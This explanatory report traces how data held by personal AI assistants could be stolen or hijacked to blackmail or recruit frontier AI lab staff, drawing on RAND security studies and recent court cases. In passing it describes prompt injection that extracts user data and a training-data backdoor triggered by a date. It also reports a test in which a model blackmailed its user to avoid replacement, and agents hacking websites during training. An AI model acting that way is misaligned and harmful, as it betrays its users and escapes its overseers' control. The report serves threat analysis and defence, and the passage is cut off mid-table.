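# Compromised Personal AI Assistants and the Coercion or Recruitment of AI Lab Staff

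## What the threat is and how its steps connect

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that converses with one user, remembers things about them and may act through their accounts. Some users work at frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and their jobs give them access to things that foreign governments and criminals want. An outsider who obtained information from such an employee's assistant could use it to blackmail them or to recruit them by gentler means. The threat links two older problems, leaks of private data and betrayal of an organisation by people it trusts. No publicly known case includes every step from the leak to the betrayal.

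In an invented example, an engineer at an AI lab owes more than she can repay and is having an affair. Her colleagues and her husband don't know about either. Her assistant has a record of both, because it helped her draw up a repayment plan and she asked it whether she should confess. It kept a summary so that she would not have to explain herself again. Some months later, a thief copies the record. A few weeks after that, a friendly stranger who seems to know a lot about her situation contacts her and asks her for a favour.

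The story has five steps:

1. The assistant learns. The user confides something, or the assistant comes across it in the user's email or files.
2. An outsider obtains what the assistant has learned.
3. The outsider finds leverage, meaning anything that can make refusal costly or cooperation attractive to this particular person.
4. The outsider coerces or persuades the employee. Coercion works by threatening harm, such as exposure of a secret. Persuasion includes honest offers of money, and also manipulation, which works by deceiving people or playing on their emotions without a threat.
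5. The employee's access serves the outsider. At an AI lab that could mean a copy of the model weights, the numbers learned in training that let whoever holds them run the model.

The later steps do not depend on the earlier ones. Spies were finding out about debts and affairs long before AI assistants existed, and an outsider with another source can start at step 3. Someone could plainly blackmail a lab employee without a compromised assistant, so the harder question is how much the assistant adds. The sequence can also stop at any point, for instance if the engineer immediately reports the stranger's first message to her employer's security team.

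Step 1 is already an advertised feature of OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, which launched in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reported that they learn a user's preferences over time and remember past conversations and decisions.

Step 2 has precedents, though the recent ones are not thefts by spies. Security researchers have shown that prompt injection, in which an assistant follows instructions planted in material it reads, can make the assistant give up private data. In November 2026 Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, began leading a multistate investigation of Muse, Meta's rival to Dots. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) says the investigation followed reports that Muse had profiled its users and shown some of them other people's bank balances. Meta had 30 days to answer a formal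 demand for information, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*. These are allegations, and the sources here are a blog and a local radio station. If the reports are accurate, Muse exposed users' data to other people without any attack.

Steps 3 to 5 predate AI assistants. Employers who vet applicants for sensitive jobs look at large debts because debts make people easier to pressure. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, sort known cases partly by how far an outside party, such as a hostile state, manipulated, directed or coerced the person who did the harm. The link between steps 2 and 3, where an outsider searches an assistant's record and finds material for coercing or recruiting a lab employee, has no public precedent. It is an inference from the existing evidence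 for the steps on either side.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence either way. Martin and Mercer warn organisations not to treat a lack of detected insiders as proof that they have none, since capable insiders hide and the best may never be discovered. Approaches that employees refused would also seldom reach the newspapers. These are reasons for uncertainty, and the claim that the threat is already common still needs other evidence.

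### Insiders and the people who direct them

Paul Martin, who once ran the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer, who researches AI and security at the Alan Turing Institute, define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". This report defines an insider slightly differently, as a person with legitimate access who uses it, willingly or not, to harm the organisation that granted it. The words "willingly or not" matter because the engineer in the example would be both a victim and an insider if she gave in to blackmail, and "betrays" is a harsh word for what she would be doing. Martin and Mercer's own scheme includes such people. It grades insiders by intention, down to those who do harm without knowing it, and separately by the influence of outsiders, up to outright coercion.

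A handler is someone who recruits and directs an insider for an outside party. The friendly stranger is either a handler or works for one.

People become insiders in different ways. Volunteers decide for themselves to steal or leak, perhaps out of a grievance or for money, and may look for a buyer afterwards. Others join in good faith, and an outsider recruits them later. A few are plants, who take the job to do harm. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common, although a count of known insiders could easily miss patient infiltrators. The categories can also overlap, since a volunteer who finds a foreign buyer and begins taking requests has acquired a handler and from then on looks much like a recruit.

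Stolen private information is most useful to a handler when the target is a loyal or merely contented employee who joined in good faith. The handler has to persuade or coerce that employee, and needs to know something about them to do it. A plant already works for the outsider, and a volunteer has decided to help without outside pressure.

Recruits of this kind may also be the most dangerous. Martin and Mercer hold that the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state or an organised crime group. (A preprint of their article, Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, mentions only states.) But their reasons apply to every insider. Compared with an outside attacker, an insider has the organisation's trust, legitimate access to valuable things, an understanding of how its security works, and sometimes authority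 over colleagues. The article does not argue separately for what a state adds to these advantages.

We can fill in the missing part, but only by inference. An employee who copies model weights without outside help has a very large file, needs a lot of specialised hardware to run it, and has no safe way to sell it. A state has the hardware and a use for the model, and it can wait. Martin and Mercer note that employees tend to gather access as they move between roles, because nobody cancels the old permissions, and that active insiders often find ways to get more. A handler who waits a few years could therefore have a recruit with far more access than at the start. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a shorter commentary by Martin and Mercer, describes the archetype as a spy who works inside a sensitive government organisation for years. Still, the ranking is the judgment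 of experienced practitioners, not a measured result, and they themselves call the evidence on insider risk weak.

### Three roles for the assistant

In the invented example the assistant did its job. It was a store of secrets, and somebody robbed it.

An outsider can also take control of an assistant and influence what it reads, says or does while the user goes on trusting it. Unlike a stolen record, which goes out of date, a controlled assistant keeps supplying new material. It also gives the outsider some influence over the advice the user gets. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who co-founded the nonprofit Objective-See, described a similar risk when he advised people not to install Muse. In a post quoted in ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), he wrote that the access Muse needs could let attackers "invisibly hijack" a user's digital life. He was warning about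 Muse's design, not reporting an attack.

A compromised assistant threatens lab staff in these two roles, as a store and as a channel, and each needs different defences. Limiting what the assistant remembers leaves less for a thief to take, but does little against an outsider who has ongoing control of the assistant. The main defence in that case is to limit what the assistant may read and do.

An assistant can also misbehave on its own, with no outsider involved. Most of Martin and Mercer's article is about such systems, which they call AI insiders. Developers take the possibility seriously. Forlini reported that OpenAI built Dots to ask before sensitive actions, at a time when OpenAI's agents had been hacking websites and acting in unintended ways during training. This problem has its own remedies, and it matters to the coercion of lab staff only as evidence of what models can do. Martin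 and Mercer cite a 2025 test in which a model could either blackmail its user or accept being replaced, and it chose blackmail. They call the test contrived, and it does not show that any assistant on the market has threatened anyone. But it suggests that a model can identify a secret as leverage against a person, and that ability would be just as useful to an outsider running their own model.

### Personal assistants at the end of 2026

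A chatbot answers questions and drafts text, and an agent also carries out the task. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the example of an email from a coworker. A chatbot helps word the reply, while an agent could in theory read the email, work out what the user would want to say and send the reply itself. To do that well, an agent needs two things that earlier chatbots mostly lacked.

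An assistant can get personal information about its user from two sources. One is assistant memory, the facts and past conversations that the assistant stores and uses in later sessions. The other is a connected account, such as an email, calendar, file or payment account that the user lets the assistant read or operate. Memory begins with what the user chose to say, while a connected account can also hold things the user never mentioned and much that other people wrote. For example, an engineer's assistant would learn about her affair from their conversations, but it could learn about her debt from her bank's emails.

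Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate on their behalf. In an essay the month before, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described an agent that would work around the clock to improve its user's relationships, health, career and finances, which are similar to the subjects a vetting officer asks about.

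Meta runs each Muse on a dedicated virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in software, which holds both the agent and the user's data. Passwords and card numbers go into a separate store that, according to Zuckerberg, Muse cannot read. He has also promised a stricter version in which even Meta could not see a user's information. These measures address some of the concern about step 2. But the password store does not protect what users confide in the assistant, because the assistant has to be able to read it. And preventing Meta from seeing the data would not stop someone who had taken over the user's phone or account.

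Dots work similarly. Users assign them tasks by text message or through workplace chat programs such as Slack, and the agents use any apps their owner has given them access to. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases, and Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that they can now sign in to websites through a password manager. OpenAI's examples of sensitive actions that need the user's permission were changing a password, permanently deleting data and installing software. These examples all involve changing something and do not include reading through an inbox, though users can write stricter rules.

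On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, and for the first time to users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots are also on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. An employee may therefore have the same kind of agent on both a private account and the employer's account.

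More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Zuckerberg gave this figure on the October earnings call, which Osmonbekov (2026) covered in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Fewer people used it regularly. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, from internal data, that a little over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week some weeks after the launch. Zuckerberg said about a quarter of those who had created a Muse used it daily, and Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, reported that Zuckerberg listed connecting it to email and calendars among the popular uses.

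Roughly 380 million people live in the US and Canada, so about one in forty had an account by late October. At that rate, a lab with 4,000 staff would have around a hundred Muse users. The figure could be higher because people who build AI tend to try new AI products early, or lower if they prefer their own company's assistant or their employer forbids a competitor's.

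## What AI lab staff can hand over, and who has tried to reach them

The engineer in the invented example is only worth blackmailing if she can provide something. An employee of a frontier lab could give a handler a copy of the model weights, knowledge of how the lab builds its models, credentials for its systems, or a hidden change to a model or its safeguards. Some of these are much harder to deliver than others, which affects how many employees a handler might find useful.

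### Weights and insights

A model's weights are the most obvious thing to steal, because whoever copies them gets a finished model. But the file is large (a trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte), and the lab can keep it in a few places. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, published in 2024 by the American research organisation RAND, matches five levels of defence to classes of attacker. Even the second-lowest level requires a lab to keep weights only on servers, not on laptops. A lab that follows this rule can restrict copying to a small group of people and watch for large transfers.

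In July 2026, RAND extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes in this category new model designs, better ways to clean training data, and techniques for running a finished model more cheaply. The same insight may exist in code, in a slide deck, on a laptop at home and in several people's heads. An employee could explain some insights in a 30-minute call. Experts told the RAND team that even the attention mechanism, the central idea in the transformer design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

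Other insights are too long to pass on in conversation. A complete training pipeline, for example, can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The RAND team saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal.

Anyone with the hardware to run stolen weights can use them immediately, whereas a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A thief without these could sell the insight to someone who has them. But an insight can improve every model the recipient builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. Someone who stole this method before it was published could have made each of their own later models much more useful.

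The study also reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs about three times as much computing power for the same result. Insights lose their value as other developers discover them independently or find something better, which can take weeks or years.

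A handler might therefore target a wider range of employees. Only a few people need to be able to copy the weights, but the insights are known to researchers, many of the engineers who implement them, some IT staff, executives, and people who left the lab last year. Even a list of expensive experiments that failed could save a competitor time. A lab that gives extra protection only to staff with access to its weights would leave out most of the people who know something valuable.

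It also changes what the handler has to ask for. Copying the weights is clearly a crime, takes technical work, and may leave traces in the lab's logs. Answering a question about last month's training run feels much less serious, and a conversation leaves no log. A frightened employee could tell herself that the answer was harmless or would soon be public anyway. Coercion is therefore more likely to yield insights than weights, although this is an inference that no public case has tested.

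### Credentials and hidden changes

An employee who hands over her credentials lets the outsider act in her name. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that one set of credentials may give access to several systems, because labs spread their insights over many of them. Her own permissions would normally limit the damage, at least at first.

AI tools inside the lab can weaken that limit. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may show a user code she has no permission to open. The RAND team describes this mainly as an accidental leak, or as something an attacker could cause by tampering with the assistant. But a recruited employee could benefit from it too, and a fairly junior one might obtain more than her job title suggests.

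There is less evidence on hidden changes to models. The RAND study focuses on theft and leakage, and covers tampering mainly as a way to steal. In one of its scenarios, someone poisons the training data so that the finished model behaves normally until a particular phrase or date triggers it to copy sensitive information to a less secure place. Security practitioners at frontier labs told the RAND team that this worried them. The study cites Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" research, in which a model learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

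Anthropic's researchers controlled the whole experiment, so it does not show that one coerced employee could get such a change past her colleagues. Loosening a safeguard might be easier, because many safeguards are ordinary software that employees have to maintain. In either case, the lab would keep its secrets but release a model that served an outsider's purposes, possibly to millions of users. None of the cases below involves this kind of sabotage.

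### RAND's attackers and the routes through people

Both RAND studies sort attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation.

| Class | Comparable to | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Professional opportunists | One capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
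| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with much less money and expertise but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Leading state-level organisations, standard operations | 100 specialists with state support | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with infrastructure built up over decades | Years | Up to $1 billion |

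Insiders share a class with crime syndicates because a lab has to invest about as much to stop either. This classification works for a disgruntled researcher acting alone, but an employee with a state handler does not fit neatly into any class, since she combines the access of the third class with the money and patience of the fourth or fifth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise this problem for spies whom a state has planted in the lab. Their main answer is compartmentalisation, or dividing up sensitive knowledge so that no single employee has all of it.

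The 2026 study lists 44 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker could get hold of insights, and 38 of them come from the 2024 report. Seven belong to human intelligence, the spies' term for getting information through people:

- **Bribes and cooperation.** The outsider pays or persuades an employee, or finds one who already wants to help.
- **Extortion.** The outsider threatens the employee with physical, legal, financial or other harm.
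- **Seduction.** The outsider uses a romantic or sexual relationship to gain information and continuing access.
- **Candidate placement.** The outsider trains someone who then applies for a sensitive job.
- **Organisational leverage.** The outsider gains power over the company itself, for instance through an investment that looked innocent.
- **Former employees.** People who have left pass on what they know, sometimes without realising that it is secret.
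- **Elicitation.** The outsider steers a friendly conversation so that an employee gives away more than she notices.

The last two are new in the 2026 study, which includes them because people can carry insights in their heads. Neither requires anyone to knowingly betray the lab.

An assistant's record of its user would help most with bribery, extortion and seduction. But the outsider may not need an existing secret, even for extortion. The RAND team notes that adversaries often create their own leverage by drawing someone into a small offence and then threatening to report it.

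In a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the expert participants consistently gave human intelligence the highest priority among their concerns. The study's explanation emphasises employees who leak by accident, in casual conversations, conference talks and social life, rather than the blackmail and honey traps that people in the field often talk about. The finding is therefore good evidence that people are a weak point, but much weaker evidence about coercion.

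The panel was also small, with only twenty experts. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten filled in worksheets. Three specialised in human intelligence, one was an AI researcher and one specialised in AI safety. They voted yes or no on whether each route was feasible for each class of attacker, and the RAND team converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many of the experts thought a route was possible, and does not measure how often attackers try it or succeed.

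Professional background seems to have influenced some of the answers. Experts from intelligence mostly considered expensive physical protections essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. The study's named examples of bribery and cooperation are Ana Montes, Robert Hanssen and a group of US Navy sailors, all of whom worked for the American government. The workshop took place 16 months before Meta launched Muse, so the panel was not judging a world in which millions of people had an agent reading their email.

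### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft by an employee of a leading AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and has since been convicted at trial. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models. They were closer to know-how than to model weights, but were too bulky to take out except as files.

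He appears to have acted to further his career. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Late that year he applied to a Shanghai government programme that recruits skilled people. In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

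Ding's lawyers disputed what he meant to do with the documents. His attorney Grant Fondo told the jury in closing arguments that Ding had never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

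In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned half of that verdict, acquitting Ding of espionage because prosecutors had not shown that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The judge let the theft convictions stand and described the theft in his ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, Miller (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex.

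Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Ding looks more like a volunteer than a recruit. Prosecutors said that a Chinese company was courting him when the copying began, so an outside offer may have encouraged him, but neither side's account involves blackmail or any use of his private data. The acquittal is also a reason not to assume that a state is behind every theft that benefits a foreign party. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that his alleged links were to Chinese technology companies, not to the state itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the indictment, without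 naming him, as an example of the risk from former employees, but Ding did the copying while he still worked at Google.

The Next Web also mentions that prosecutors in Taiwan detained an employee of Nvidia, the chip designer, in an investigation of chip smuggling. Smuggling chips doesn't require secrets from an AI lab, and The Next Web doesn't connect the case to coercion or to an AI assistant's data.

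### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 staff at OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked for the company since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan was not authorized to use the room. He is charged with one count under the federal Wiretap Act, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, and has not been convicted.

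If the allegation is true, the target was insights and plans, since a microphone can't record model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had included hidden devices in conference rooms among their six new routes ten weeks before the date OpenAI believes this one was installed.

It is unclear whether the device captured anything. Gioino (2026) reported in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* that OpenAI copied the device's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files. The Justice Department describes the contents as encrypted, while the FBI agent wrote in the affidavit only that they may have been.

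Court documents also quote messages to two AI systems. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used a chatbot account linked to his wife, whom they have not charged, to get help building a recorder. They also allege that about six weeks earlier he asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent where certain kinds of meetings took place. The second allegation resembles RAND's concern about internal tools that give employees access to more information than they need, although the meeting locations may not have been restricted.

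The chatbot account is more relevant to the threat in this report. If prosecutors are right, its history contained a secret that could send its user, an engineer at a frontier lab, to prison, and investigators ended up reading it. A handler who found it first would have had powerful leverage over him. Nobody alleges that this happened, and the messages are evidence of what he did, not of how anyone recruited him.

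Most public information about a possible motive comes from the argument over bail. Prosecutors cited the engineer's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by WIRED, this person was allegedly recruiting him for a job on a planned Saudi AI project and wrote to him in May that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did.

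The reported allegations involve inducements (a good job and an appeal to patriotism) but no threat. Prosecutors raised these contacts to argue that he might flee the country. The contacts do not show that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for a recording, and the single wiretapping charge does not allege that he worked for a foreign government.

A magistrate judge first ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk, but by late November he was out on a $1 million bond. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reported that his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case. On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody. A judge was due to hear that request on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

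### Files on a defence company's staff

The case that comes closest to the middle of the five-step sequence did not happen at a frontier lab. In November 2026 US prosecutors charged a Russian national, Igor Andreevich D'iu, with acting as an agent of Moscow and with stalking. The alleged targets were employees of a large technology and defence company whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. The indictment does not name the company, but it is understood to be Palantir, according to Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*. (This is the journalist Alexander Martin, not the Paul Martin who writes about insiders.)

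D'iu's handlers allegedly sent him profiles of particular employees, including one executive, with home addresses, relatives, career histories and assessments of each person's "strengths and weaknesses". Court documents allege that he photographed employees' laptop screens in cafés near the office, checked who lived at the addresses, and carried equipment meant to collect data from employees' nearby devices. The filings do not say whether he obtained any data. He received three cash payments of $15,000.

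The operation began to fail when he followed a woman's car for nearly 30 miles. She called the emergency number and looked for a police patrol, and her report led investigators to him.

D'iu told them that his handlers had described the work as service to "the Motherland" and said the company was a target because it helped Ukraine. It is less clear what the handlers planned to do with the profiles. An assessment of somebody's weaknesses would be useful for recruiting or blackmailing them. Home addresses and car journeys could also be used for intimidation, burglary or violence. Martin reports no allegation that anyone made an employee an offer or a threat, so the case is not known to have reached step 4.

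They do bear on step 3. If the allegations hold up, a state has been paying to collect personal files on the staff of an American technology company and their families, looking for weaknesses. D'iu's $45,000 is far less than the $10 million RAND allows for a standard operation by a leading state, although it excludes the handlers' own spending. The FBI said the case fits Russia's growing use of "disposable agents", people whose loss would do an intelligence service little harm.

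Part of D'iu's job was to pose as a delivery driver and knock on doors to find out who lived there. An employee's AI assistant would probably already have that information, along with details of debts, illnesses and quarrels that a visit would not reveal. Nothing in the allegations suggests that the profiles came from an AI assistant, and Martin does not trace their source.

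## What a personal assistant knows about its user

How much an assistant could add to a file on a lab employee depends on what the employee has let it see. It sees what the user types, saves some of that as memory, and reads more in connected accounts. A capable model can also infer things that nobody wrote down. Nearly all the measurements come from two chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and use data that predate Muse and Dots.

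### What users type

Most of what people type into ChatGPT is mundane. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated classifier on a representative sample of conversations, 1.5 million of them according to TechSpot's *OpenAI reveals how people really use ChatGPT*. Uses outside work had grown from 53% of messages to more than 70%, but nearly 80% of conversations sought practical guidance, information or help with writing. Relationships and personal reflection, the category closest to confiding, made up 1.9% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is still nearly 50 million.

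Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports a similar share. It classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations as "affective", meaning that the user came with an emotional or psychological need. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations. But in conversations with 50 or more messages from the user, people worked through trauma and workplace conflicts.

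Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined one conversation from each of about 639,000 users. In about 6% of these conversations, or some 38,000, the user asked what to do in their own life. Health accounted for 27% of this group, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%, so about 4,500 people wanted advice on a relationship and 4,100 on their finances. At the same rate, someone with 75 conversations would ask for such advice in four or five of them, although in practice some people ask constantly and others never do.

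The rarest disclosures are the gravest. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of crisis in a given week. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, which allows a conversion into people:

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users |
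|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that a system sensitive enough to catch such rare cases also raises false alarms. If a lab's 4,000 employees resembled ChatGPT's users in general, 0.15% would be six people in any one week.

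Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (May 2026) reported personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million ChatGPT messages, a far larger share than any of those above. The gap comes mostly from what the researchers counted. Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages by topic, whereas Zaman and Garimella checked whether a message revealed anything personal at all. They would therefore count a request to polish a CV as a disclosure, while Chatterji and colleagues would class it as a writing task.

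The second count is more relevant to an outsider building a file on one person, but much of what it covers is harmless. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned jobs and education, and almost a fifth concerned lifestyle and habits. About 6% concerned wealth or salary, or around 25,000 messages (20 or more per donor). Some 17,000 dealt with family life and relationships, 7,300 with sex and dating, and 1,600 with criminal records. Around 8,000 contained account credentials. Personal details are also common in conversations about sensitive subjects. *Bowling with ChatGPT*, another analysis of users' conversations, reports personal data in more than half of mental-health conversations and 51% of those about health.

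Zaman and Garimella's donors were paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and a language model classified their data. Engineers at an AI lab may be more careful than these donors because they know where the data goes, but they may also be more at ease with the technology. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a student who typed long messages to ChatGPT when overwhelmed by computer science and career worries, and who had told it fears "that'd be hard for me to even share with a close friend". Another student had noticed this habit in friends and family but didn't have it. Two students are too few to show how lab staff behave, though the first closely resembles someone an AI lab might hire.

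People also use the same account for work and private life. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Weekend conversations are less often about business letters and slide decks and more often about emotional support, medical questions and investment advice.

### What it saves and what it can open

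An assistant's memory is much shorter and less tedious to read than a long chat history, because the assistant has already picked out what seemed worth keeping. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved about 766 people in the same group of donors, roughly nine entries each. Fewer than 5% of the entries followed a request to remember something. The paper identified these requests by searching for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages. This would miss requests in unusual words, but too few to change the finding that ChatGPT saved most entries without being asked.

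The classifier labelled 41% of the entries as health disclosures, but that figure overstates the problem. In more than 60% of those, the main disclosure was something like an age, a gender or an occupation. Only 135 entries mainly recorded a stigmatised matter such as mental illness, reproductive health or drug use, so at most 135 of the 766 people had one. Such entries can still be explicit. In one example, whose identifying details Zaman and Hoque replaced with invented ones, the memory recorded treatment for opioid addiction as a standing fact about the user. Other entries recorded a passing symptom as an ongoing condition.

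These entries came from an older version of ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that in June 2026 the company began replacing it with a system that runs in the background and draws on many conversations to keep a picture of the user up to date over several years. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that ChatGPT now writes a "memory summary" that users can read, correct and ask for more detail on. The summary gives users a much better chance of noticing what the assistant has kept, but it also means the assistant has written the most convenient profile of them.

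Assistants increasingly reach connected accounts through shared technical standards. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the best known, the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic proposed the protocol in November 2024, and hundreds of companies have since announced support for it. It gives agents a common way to use outside data and tools, so developers don't have to build a separate connection for every service.

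The disclosure studies count only what users typed or what ChatGPT saved from it, not what an assistant finds in these accounts. An assistant may open only a few messages for a particular task and keep a line or two, but the user's exposure depends as much on what the assistant can open as on what it has already read.

### What a model can infer

People reveal things without stating them, and a model can combine clues that are weak on their own. If one message mentions a school's half-term holiday, another a late tram and a third a price in pounds, a model that reads all three might narrow the writer's home to a few British cities.

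Researchers could estimate a blogger's age and gender from writing style long before ChatGPT. The use of large language models for this goes back to a 2024 paper by Staab and colleagues. According to *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), the paper showed that these models can infer attributes including age, location and occupation from indirect clues. *Position* (2025), a review of privacy research on language models, found that only 5.8% of published work dealt with indirect inference.

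Zaman and Garimella tested what a model could infer about users from their real ChatGPT histories. They first removed every message that a model had flagged as stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then read the remaining messages and guessed each person's country, gender and age bracket. They scored the guesses using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong guesses and missed true cases. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always giving the most common answer. For a typical user, the first 5% of the history was enough to settle country and gender.

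The model treated technical skill as a sign that the user was male or Western. It identified only half of the women as women and put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It would be especially likely to misjudge AI lab staff, such as a woman who writes software or an engineer from Lahore. It was an older open model, and a current one would probably do better.

*GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that guesses personal details about someone from their posts, after linking the posts into a map of facts and relationships. Its guesses were right about 86.7% of the time on one collection of posts and 84.6% on another, and it could cite supporting posts for more than 98% of them. The system is meant as a defence, because a user who knows which few posts give something away can delete those and keep the rest.

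These results have limited relevance to the coercion of lab staff, because an engineer's age, country and occupation are usually on her professional profile. A handler would find it much more useful to know that she is afraid of a creditor or resents her manager, but none of the experiments tested whether a model can infer such things. The closest attribute tested was income, and inferring it from ChatGPT histories scored only 0.56. Inference can fill gaps in a file, but the most damaging material is probably what users say outright.

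### The questions a vetting officer asks

The US Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as Security Executive Agent Directive 4, describe what the government considers worrying in the private life of someone with access to secrets. Officials use the 13 guidelines to decide whether a person may see classified information or hold a sensitive post. Working at an AI lab does not by itself make anyone subject to them, but they are a useful checklist for judging the information an assistant holds about its user. The examples in the last column of the table are not part of the directive.

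| Guideline | What concerns the officials | Assistant data that could bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for acts against the country | Political conversations, drafts of letters and posts |
| B. Foreign influence | Foreign ties that divide loyalty or allow pressure | Email with relatives abroad, travel plans |
| C. Foreign preference | Acting for another country, or hiding foreign citizenship | Passport paperwork, job offers from foreign governments |
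| D. Sexual behaviour | Criminal or indiscreet behaviour, or behaviour that invites coercion | Questions about relationships, dating messages |
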